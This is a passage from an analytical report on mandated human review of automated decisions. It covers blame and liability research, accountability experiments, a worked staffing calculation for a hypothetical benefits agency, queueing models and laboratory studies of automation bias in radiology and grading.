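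The second study's regression coefficients imply that a human supervisor who fails to correct a machine's error receives, on average, about 70 points of blame and the machine about 60. If she overrides a machine that was right, she receives about 83 and the machine about 22. Awad and colleagues analysed the two cases separately, so the difference between 70 and 83 is only suggestive. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer who cares mainly about avoiding blame is safer going along with the machine, because it then receives more of the blame if the decision is wrong.

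Research on radiologists suggests the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), this was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died in the other. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. Jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had detected the abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells such software, reports in its blog post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9 per cent judged against the radiologist in that situation.

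Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had agreed with the AI when both were wrong, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In that situation the software gives the human some protection, which is the reverse of a crumple zone. The comparison doesn't show whether jurors would have held the software's maker liable, because they were judging the radiologist's liability.

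Together, the two lines of research suggest that fear of blame could lead reviewers to rubber-stamp AI decisions. A radiologist who rejects an AI finding takes a personal legal risk, while one who accepts it risks, at worst, an unnecessary follow-up for the patient. But AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged the dissenting radiologist less severely once they knew how often the AI was wrong. Deployers who want reviewers to disagree with a system therefore have a reason to record its error rates and make them available in disputes.

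The way the radiologist worked also mattered. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which researchers randomly split nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. Both groups considered the same missed brain bleed and the same irreversible damage. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Visible diligence seems to protect a reviewer, but a second look takes time that the benefits official doesn't have.

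Reading a short hypothetical case differs from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear experts and argue with each other. The results are therefore better evidence of which side people tend to sympathize with than of the verdicts a radiologist should expect.

When a system limits what overseers can do, they may not hold its makers more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, with six possible actions. For some participants, a decision support system that was sometimes wrong restricted the available actions. They held the AI and its developer no more or less responsible than the other participants did.

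### Who is legally liable

The AI Act and the GDPR place no oversight duties on the individual reviewer, so a regulator who found that the official's review was a sham would pursue the city or the software company. Each member state's law determines whether a wronged applicant could also sue the official and whether the city would have to pay for her mistakes. EU product liability rules allow claims against the makers of defective products, but they mainly cover injury and property damage, so they are of little use to someone who has lost a benefit.

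Medicine is different because the individual clinician already owes the patient a duty of care. A malpractice claim generally depends on whether she met the standard expected of a competent colleague, and using AI doesn't remove that duty. California's rule reserving such refusals of care for licensed clinicians probably also makes them the natural target when a refusal is wrong.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* calls a person in this position a "liability sink", the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone. The clinician is held liable for a failure, even though others who influenced it are often more culpable. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not take, and the nurse who was supposed to check it takes the blame. The paper adds that providers use the phrase "human-in-the-loop" to pass liability to users and contractors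 while disclaiming responsibility for later harm.

The argument is persuasive where the clinician has little time and no insight into the software. It is weaker for a radiologist who reads the scan herself, can spend ten minutes on it and knows how often the software errs, since she has most of what she needs to prevent the harm. The argument also doesn't show how often clinicians pay for software errors, which only a count of judgments and settlements could establish.

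### Whether accountability improves checking

The main objection to Elish's argument is that reviewers may check decisions because they are held responsible for them. If the benefits official never had to answer for her decisions, she would have one less reason to open a file.

Some experiments support this. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability among people working with automation. One, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000, reported that accountable participants missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed the automation less often when it was wrong (errors of commission). The other appears to be *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified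 targets using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable for their performance.

The results for professionals are less clear. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, in which case telling staff that they will answer for mistakes won't make them check more carefully.

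Defenders of Elish's view can also reply that accountability works only for people who have the time and authority to act on it. Accountability can make the official want to read the file, but she still has only forty seconds to do it. This reply is sensible, but the experiments don't test it. They varied accountability and, in one case, the reliability of the aid, but not how long people had to check.

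The kind of accountability also matters. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. A moral crumple zone meets neither condition. The reviewer is blamed after the harm, and if she has a daily quota, she knows that her manager wants quick approvals. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite earlier work in which people made worse decisions when they anticipated a third party's preferences.

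An office could make reviewers' accountability more useful by telling them in advance that they will have to explain a few randomly chosen decisions each week. The sample would include approvals as well as overrides, so that reviewers couldn't avoid explaining themselves by approving everything.

### Whether blame drives reviewers away

A further claim is that constant worry will wear down reviewers who expect blame for errors they can't prevent, and that those with other options will leave. This fits Karasek's demand-control model, since the threat of punishment adds to the demands of a job without giving the worker more discretion. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams that work with AI, argues that operators can also suffer moral injury, a lasting distress over wrongdoing, when they take the blame for an incident they could not have caused without the technology around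 them.

The argument is plausible but has several steps, and the experiments on blame and accountability test almost none of them. Testing it would require measuring role conflict, fear of liability and intention to leave among people who review for a living. Awad and colleagues, like the jury researchers, asked outsiders whom they would blame, and the answers do not establish that reviewers expect this blame or worry about it. The accountability experiments measured how well people performed in simulations, not whether they would stay in such a job.

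Wilkins comes closest to measuring strain. Forty people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half of them expected to be interviewed about the game afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, but their ratings of workload, including effort and frustration, did not differ significantly. With only forty participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and an interview about a game has much lower stakes than a prosecution or a malpractice suit.

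A reviewer can also respond to the threat of blame without leaving, by agreeing with the software or by sending every doubtful case to a supervisor. Neither response would show up in turnover figures. To find out whether reviewers more often leave or become defensive, an employer with several equally busy teams could have reviewers in some teams sign decisions personally and issue the other teams' decisions in the organisation's name. If blame drives people out, more of those who sign should want to leave. If it makes them defensive, they should stay but override the software less often and miss more of the errors that the employer has deliberately placed in their files.

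## A worked calculation of how many reviewers a real check needs

The benefits official has only forty seconds per file because her employer has too few reviewers. The number it would need for a real check depends on a few quantities that most offices can measure. The inputs below are hypothetical unless attributed to a named source.

### From cases to posts

Suppose a national benefits agency uses the same software to decide 10,000 cases each working day, and a proper check takes six minutes.

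1. The checks take 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, a day.
2. A reviewer has six productive hours a day after breaks, meetings and paperwork, so the agency needs about 167 reviewers on duty.
3. Holidays, illness and courses keep each reviewer away on one working day in five. To have 167 on duty, the agency must employ about 208.
4. If 40 per cent leave each year, the agency has to replace about 83 people a year.
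5. Each recruit trains for three months before reviewing alone. About 21 people are therefore in training at any time, which brings the total to 229 posts.

The whole calculation fits into one formula, where availability is the share of working days on which a reviewer is at work:

posts = (cases per day × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × productive hours × availability) × (1 + annual turnover × training time in years)

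The formula leaves out supervisors, vacancies and the hours that experienced reviewers spend teaching recruits. If it takes a month to fill a post, about seven more posts are empty at any time.

Six minutes is a realistic figure for a limited check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes US states where experienced staff double-check food-benefit decisions before any money goes out. In one state, staff needed less than five minutes per case to check income alone, and timing exercises suggested about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 7.5 minutes per case, the agency in this calculation would need about 286 posts.

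For monitoring jobs, the calculation starts from hours instead of cases. One seat staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. A reviewer with 30 productive hours a week and 80 per cent availability supplies 24 hours, so each seat needs seven people even if no cases arise.

If the agency puts only 20 reviewers on duty, they have 120 hours for 10,000 cases, or 43 seconds per case. That is 12 per cent of the time they need. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general rule: the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough check. If the law requires a person to approve every case, each file will still carry a reviewer's name despite the shortfall.

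### What the checks find

Suppose the software gets 1 per cent of the day's 10,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers catch half of these errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the correct decisions. They therefore fix 50 of the 100 wrong decisions and overturn 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. The positive predictive value of an override, the share of overrides that are right, is about 20 per cent (50 of 248).

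The agency ends the day with 248 wrong decisions, 50 that reviewers missed and 198 that they created. Without review it would have had 100. Review could still do more good than harm, because some errors do much more damage than others. A family that is wrongly refused can lose its home, while the agency may be able to recover a wrongful payment. But the errors reviewers fix would have to be, on average, about four times as damaging as the ones they create. If all errors count equally, review helps only if the software is wrong in more than about 3.8 per cent of cases, or if reviewers overturn fewer than about 0.5 per cent of its correct decisions.

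Careful work may look pointless to the reviewer. She sees 60 files a day, catches one or two errors a week and overturns slightly more than one correct decision a day. She can't know which overrides were right unless someone tells her.

Her manager has even less reason to value her care. A colleague who approves everything finishes sooner and is right 99 per cent of the time, while a diligent reviewer's final decisions are right about 97.5 per cent of the time. A manager who ranks staff by accuracy and speed will therefore rank the colleague higher.

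More accurate software increases the review time needed to fix each error. The agency's reviewers already spend 20 hours checking for every error they fix. If the software were wrong in only 0.1 per cent of cases and reviewers performed as before, they would spend 200 hours per error fixed, and only about 2 per cent of their overrides would be right.

### How long a check should take

The yield calculation assumed that a six-minute check finds half the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of shorter checks, in which each further minute finds the same proportion of the remaining errors. If a six-minute check finds half the errors, a 43-second check finds about 8 per cent.

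The model also gives an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. This threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the time lost to a missed error minus the time needed to repair one that has been found. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking therefore saves time only if more than about 0.85 per cent of outputs are wrong. Establishing that a system's error rate is below this threshold, so that checking can stop, requires auditing 352 outputs without finding an error.

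The agency's reviewers are slower, since finding half the errors in six minutes implies an average of 8.7 minutes per error. With Lijo's other figures, the threshold error rate is about 1.5 per cent, so under the model it is not worth checking software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A six-minute check would be the best choice only if a missed error led to a loss of about 29 hours.

A family that loses its housing support may well lose more than that, but little of the loss falls on the agency. A manager who counts only the agency's time will therefore conclude that six minutes is too long, though the family's loss could reasonably justify more. The model also overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. Lijo, an independent researcher, tested two of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers, so it remains a theory of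 how people check.

### Turnover and experience

Turnover adds relatively few posts, but it makes the workforce less experienced. If reviewers leave at a constant annual rate r and the agency replaces them all, the share with less than a year's service at any time is 1 − e^(−r). That is about 33 per cent at a rate of 0.4 and 63 per cent at a rate of 1.0, where departures in a year equal the size of the workforce. The share with more than two years' service falls from 45 per cent at the lower rate to 14 per cent at the higher one.

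Suppose that reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors in their first year and 60 per cent afterwards. At a leaving rate of 0.4, the team catches about half the errors, as in the example. At a rate of 1.0, it catches 41 per cent, even though every post is filled and every case still gets six minutes.

The leaving rate is unlikely to be the same for new and experienced reviewers. If most of the people who leave go within their first few months, the same overall turnover leaves more experienced staff than a constant rate would. An agency should therefore record how long people had served when they left, because the annual turnover figure doesn't show whether recruits or veterans are leaving.

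### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Posts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 229 |
| 3 minutes per case | 115 |
| 12 minutes per case | 458 |
| 5 productive hours a day | 275 |
| 70 per cent availability | 262 |
| 20 per cent annual turnover | 219 |
| 100 per cent annual turnover | 260 |
| 6 months' training | 250 |
| Only 10 per cent of cases reviewed | 23 |

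The number of cases and the minutes per case matter most, because the number of reviewers needed rises in direct proportion to both. An agency that has to cut costs will try to reduce these first. If the law requires a person to approve every decision, the agency can reduce only the minutes per case.

Where the law allows the agency to review only selected cases, the savings depend on how well it can tell which cases are doubtful. A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. The agency would need about 90 posts at the higher rate and 68 at the lower.

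Chohlas-Wood used a simulation to compare two ways of choosing which cases to check in the US food-benefit programme, where states lack the staff to check every case thoroughly. One used only a statistical risk score, and the other combined the score with AI flags that point to a specific possible error. In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods brought payment errors below 6 per cent, the level at which penalties begin, using the score alone cost a median of about seven times as much.

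Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The simulation used no real flagging tool, and its reviewers could miss errors but never create them.

An agency that must have a person approve every decision can still check some decisions more closely than others. If it gave 1,000 doubtful cases 30 minutes each and the other 9,000 one minute each, the work would take 650 hours instead of 1,000. Reviewers would miss most errors among the 9,000, so this works only if the agency can reliably identify the doubtful cases.

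### Why queues grow near full capacity

With exactly 167 reviewers on duty, the agency has almost no slack. If ten of them are ill for a week, the rest can check 9,420 cases a day and the backlog reaches 2,900 by Friday. When the ten return, the team can clear only 20 old cases a day on top of the new ones, so clearing the backlog would take 145 working days. With 177 reviewers on duty, clearing it would take about five working days.

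Queues also form when everyone is at work, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard result in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. If a single reviewer's cases arrive at random and take six minutes each on average, with a standard deviation of six minutes, the average wait is 24 minutes when she is busy 80 per cent of the time, 114 minutes at 95 per cent and almost ten hours at 99 per cent.

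A large team that shares one queue can work much closer to full capacity before waits become long, because someone is usually about to finish a case. But the team must still be able to complete more cases per hour than it is sent, a condition that *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives for several reviewers. Otherwise the backlog keeps growing.

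Missed errors add to the workload when they return as complaints or corrections. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand but an average of 51 minutes with AI help, including later repairs. But a few repairs take very long, so waits are longer with AI unless the manual team was already using more than about 76 per cent of its capacity.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model also predicts that reviewers will check less as the queue grows, since every minute spent on one case delays the others. In one calculation, a reviewer examines any output with at least an 11 per cent chance of being wrong. When risky outputs become more common and the queue lengthens, she examines only those with at least a 33 per cent chance. The model explains some rubber-stamping without assuming that reviewers are biased or tired, but Bartolucci and Vivo did not test it on real reviewers.

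*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system, pause less urgent AI agents or add reviewers. For the benefits agency, slowing the system would mean releasing only as many proposals as reviewers can check at six minutes each. Applicants would then wait longer for a decision.

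### Published estimates

The best-known cost estimate for the EU AI Act is far below the agency's bill. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) put the cost of human oversight at €7,764 per AI system: €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's post, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour.

At that hourly rate, €7,764 pays for about 243 hours of checking. The agency would need 1,000 hours a day, so it would use those up in a quarter of a day. Over 250 working days, the checking would cost €8 million, excluding pay for absence or training.

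The comparison is not entirely fair, because the study estimated the cost for an average system and acknowledged great uncertainty about what oversight would involve. A tenth of a post may be enough for a specialist who watches a system's overall performance. But one of the study's own examples of oversight is a refusal of social security benefits that takes effect only after a person has reviewed it, and the study's total includes no time for individual reviews. At six minutes per file, a reviewer working a tenth of full time could check about six files a day. A deployer that used the figure to budget for approval work would have far too few staff.

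The EU's planned travel authorisation for visa-free visitors, ETIAS, gives a better idea of what case review requires. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects the system to approve about 97 per cent of applications automatically and send 3 per cent to people. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Central Unit* page, the central unit employs more than 200 staff, including those who help travellers and carriers, and is to operate around the clock. That figure excludes staff in the national units, which make the final decision on applications the central unit passes to them.

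EUbusiness puts the share of applications that match a database entry slightly higher, at about 5 per cent. It expects the central unit to clear most of these, leaving 1 to 2 per cent of all applications for the national units. So most applications the software flags for review should still be approved.

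## Laboratory experiments on people checking automated decisions

The staffing calculation had to assume what share of the software's errors reviewers catch and what share of its correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Laboratory experiments can measure these rates because the experimenter knows the right answer to every case. In a watch task, people monitor a display for a long time and report an occasional signal. In a visual search task, they look through images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, and the experimenter varies how often a target is present. In a decision task, they judge cases with advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong. The benefits official's work has elements of all three, since she has a long queue, few errors to find and a proposal already on her screen.

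### Long watches

In Mackworth's clock test, the classic vigilance task, people monitored a simulated radar-type display for infrequent signals. Their detection accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Many later experiments found the same decline. Grier and colleagues also found that people doing a simulated factory inspection task experienced this kind of monitoring as hard work.

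The decline doesn't appear in every experiment. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an argument that the decline may be easier to see in a group's average than in any one person. If so, a half-hour limit on monitoring would be a reasonable rule for a team but would poorly predict when a particular reviewer will start to miss things.

Vigilance experiments are more relevant to monitoring jobs than to approval work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in these experiments appear only briefly, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A benefits file also stays on the screen, so an official can look away for a few seconds without missing anything. It is a more serious problem for her that errors are rare.

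### Rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target, in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

Experts at work have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, so that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than were missed in the daily work. *Individual differences predict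 low prevalence visual search performance* cites this experiment in putting radiologists' miss rate for rare targets as high as 30 per cent. Of the prevalence experiments, the 2013 study is the most useful for judging mandated review because it measured experts doing their ordinary job.

People may miss rare targets for several reasons. They may get into the habit of pressing "absent" and do so too quickly, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* considers a factor in some circumstances. They may also become more inclined to decide that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare. An undo button could help an official who clicks "confirm" by reflex, but not one who was thinking about something else.

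Rarity may matter less when the target is easy to see. In the experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was relatively easy. The official might therefore still notice an absurd income figure on the summary screen after a hundred files without errors, but miss a subtler error.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets: giving them bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers. It also led to more false alarms. Extra minutes per file may therefore not be enough. But slowing down someone who is searching a single image is different from giving an official time to open a document she would otherwise leave unread.

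Sending only doubtful cases to reviewers raises the share of errors among the cases they see, though perhaps not by much. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe calculated that if software removed half of all mammograms from the radiologists' queue, the prevalence of cancer in the rest would rise only from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. The benefits agency could raise the share of errors further if its software were unusually good at recognising doubtful files. If the most doubtful tenth contained every error, the error rate there would be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Even when targets appear in 10 per cent of cases, untrained people in search experiments can miss 40 per cent or more of them.

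### An AI that gradually fails

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical students and doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation, whereas people in the prevalence experiments above received no advice from a machine.

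The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

In the first block, participants were right 81 per cent of the time, less often than if they had accepted every recommendation. In the last block, they were right 58 per cent of the time, which was worse than people did without help, although they had clearly rejected many wrong recommendations. Some participants gave an answer before seeing the recommendation, and these first answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning.

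The AI was wrong on all ten yes-or-no questions, so a participant who realised this could have got them all right by giving the opposite answer each time. But only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second in the other three blocks. An employer should therefore decide which standard it wants its reviewers to meet. If the software is nearly always right, a reviewer can easily make the results worse, as the benefits agency's reviewers did in the staffing calculation.

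Reviewers can do worse than the machine by deferring to it too little, as well as too much. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers were less accurate than it would have been alone, which suggests that they gave its estimate too little weight.

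### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A popular proposal is to make reviewers decide for themselves before the software shows its answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Schlicker and colleagues, reported that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. Half of the participants in the heart-sound trial had to classify each recording before seeing the software's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues predicted that this group would be better at overriding bad recommendations.

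Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate, so they must have given up some correct answers after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Participants' loss of confidence may explain this. Their confidence fell over the session even though their unaided accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard the system was 96 per cent accurate may have taken each disagreement as evidence that they themselves were wrong. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and the pictures did not match the sounds, so either could have caused the result.

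*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some evidence on why people revise a first judgment. Radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reassessed the images. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI. A second look can therefore mean a fresh examination of the case or simply reassurance, and a log of revised decisions is not enough to tell which occurred.

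The method disappointed in one trial, but it might work better with more information about the patient or with training that makes the reviewer's role clear. It takes longer, but Schlicker and colleagues think it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. The reason for the benefits office to have officials decide some files unaided is therefore more to preserve their skill than to catch errors the same day. Officials who never see the software's proposal for those files also can't abandon a correct decision because of it.

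### Identical grades with different labels

The heart-sound task was difficult, so participants had some reason to defer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used an error that was easy to find. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise each, with the five answers marked correct or incorrect and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too generous in the other, where only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. Each teacher was told at random that either a colleague or an AI had suggested the grade.

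When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade if the suggestion was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 points away if it was attributed to an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggested grade was too generous, their grades were 1.9 points away with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

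Labelling the suggested grade as automated explains only a small part of the error. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the harsh grade, and who had the information they needed on the screen, still gave grades that were off by nearly half of the original three-point error. They had only one exercise to grade, so declining attention over time can't be the reason. Any suggested answer seems to bias people towards it from the first case, and rest breaks would not prevent this.

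The effect of the AI label on harsh grades is still worrying for mandated review. A wrongful refusal is a harsh error, the kind that most harms someone applying for housing support. If officials behaved like these teachers, they would be slower to correct a refusal proposed by software than the same refusal proposed by a colleague. Nobody has shown that officials do this, and grading a fictional exercise is very different from refusing someone a home.

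It is less clear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the effect to teachers' perceptions of the AI's ability. But they asked about those perceptions only after teachers had graded, so some teachers may have been justifying the grade they had just given. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's, whether the grade was harsh or generous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent.

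The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. The evidence that these groups differ from other teachers is weaker, and is not a sound basis for choosing reviewers. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that people comfortable with technology will be best at checking it.

### Experience with mammograms

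High turnover leaves an office with less experienced reviewers, so it matters whether experience protects people against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The radiologists then gave their own ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

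| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience made little difference when the software's suggestion was correct. It helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group then got more than half of the ratings wrong. An office that loses its experienced staff may therefore see no change in its results until the software gives a wrong suggestion.

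*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these percentages directly to practice because the AI was simulated, but smaller experiments support the general pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers. In a Milan study of six breast radiologists (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*), readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases (AuntMinnieEurope, *Women's Imaging Insider*).

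Experience seems to help less when the AI fails to flag something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and the same cases six weeks later with commercial AI software. Their median detection rate for cancers that the software missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

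When the software flagged healthy tissue, by contrast, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent without AI. They may have examined the prompts and rejected them. But they may also have become less willing to recall patients in the second round, which would explain both the additional missed cancers and the additional healthy women cleared. Because everyone read without AI first, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of a second reading. The fall in detection is still striking, since familiarity with the images should, if anything, have helped readers find the cancers.

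If the same holds in the benefits office, experienced officials will be better at rejecting a false fraud alert than at finding a problem in a file with no alert. An employer that counts only how often officials dismiss false alerts would then overestimate how well they check.

### Effort and fatigue during a session

Few experiments on AI review measure how tired people become, but the mammography readers' eye movements gave some indication of their effort. When the AI missed a cancer, their eyes paused on slightly fewer points, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without AI. This small difference suggests that they were looking less actively as well as deferring to the AI. Prompts also created work. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

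*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports the most direct test of fatigue. Participants stayed awake into the night and, over several sessions, looked for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. Their performance did not fall, even at one in the morning, when their alertness dropped considerably.

This is weak evidence that automation protects tired people. All the late sessions used the software, so they can't show how tired people would have done without it. Participants' accuracy also had little room to fall. They reported a target about 80 per cent of the time when there was one and, at the start, about as often when there was none. An official who sends nearly every file for investigation could be just as consistent when tired.

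In the heart-sound trial, average confidence fell from about 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale over 40 recordings. Confidence is not a measure of fatigue, but if disagreement with software makes competent reviewers doubt themselves within one session, months of it could make them less willing to override the software or stay in the job. None of the experiments here lasted long enough to test this.

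### Error rates and the length of the job

The software in these experiments was wrong far more often than any organisation would accept in daily use. The benefits agency in the last row is hypothetical.

| Setting | Cases per person | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 | 100 per cent |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 40 | 50 per cent |
| Taib and colleagues | 60 with AI | 47 per cent |
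| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 | 24 per cent |
| Benefits agency | 60 a day | 1 per cent |

Experimenters need many errors because otherwise they would have to keep people for weeks to collect enough data. If only 1 per cent of decisions were wrong, a participant who checked 60 cases would usually see one error or none. The prevalence experiments suggest that people would miss a larger share of errors if errors were that rare, which would make the laboratory results too optimistic. But a reviewer who works with the same software for a year may learn where it usually goes wrong, which these participants had no chance to do. It is not clear which effect is stronger, so an employer can't use a detection rate from any of these experiments in a staffing plan.

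The experiments' low stakes add to the uncertainty. No patient depended on the answers in the heart-sound trial, and the teachers' reward was a 50-cent donation to charity for each completed survey. Participants might have tried harder with a real patient or student. They might also have deferred more to the AI if they could have been sued for contradicting it.

Of the four things that make mandated review sustainable, laboratory experiments can therefore mainly test whether reviewers catch errors, and only under experimental conditions. Workload and stress ratings give a little evidence about health by showing how demanding a session feels, but burnout takes much longer to develop. Experiments can't test whether organisations can fill the posts or whether reviewers stay in them, because participants volunteer for a short task, such as classifying 40 heart sounds, rather than taking a job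 they could later leave.

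## What screening, surveillance and control-room jobs can tell us

Laboratory experiments are too short to show whether people would stay in a reviewing job. Airport screeners, CCTV operators, process-plant operators and air traffic controllers have done similar work for decades. None of them performs legally required review of automated decisions, but they all have to notice rare problems among many normal cases. Their experience is most informative where an employer changed one condition of the job and kept the task the same.

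### Airport screeners and the 2023 pay rise

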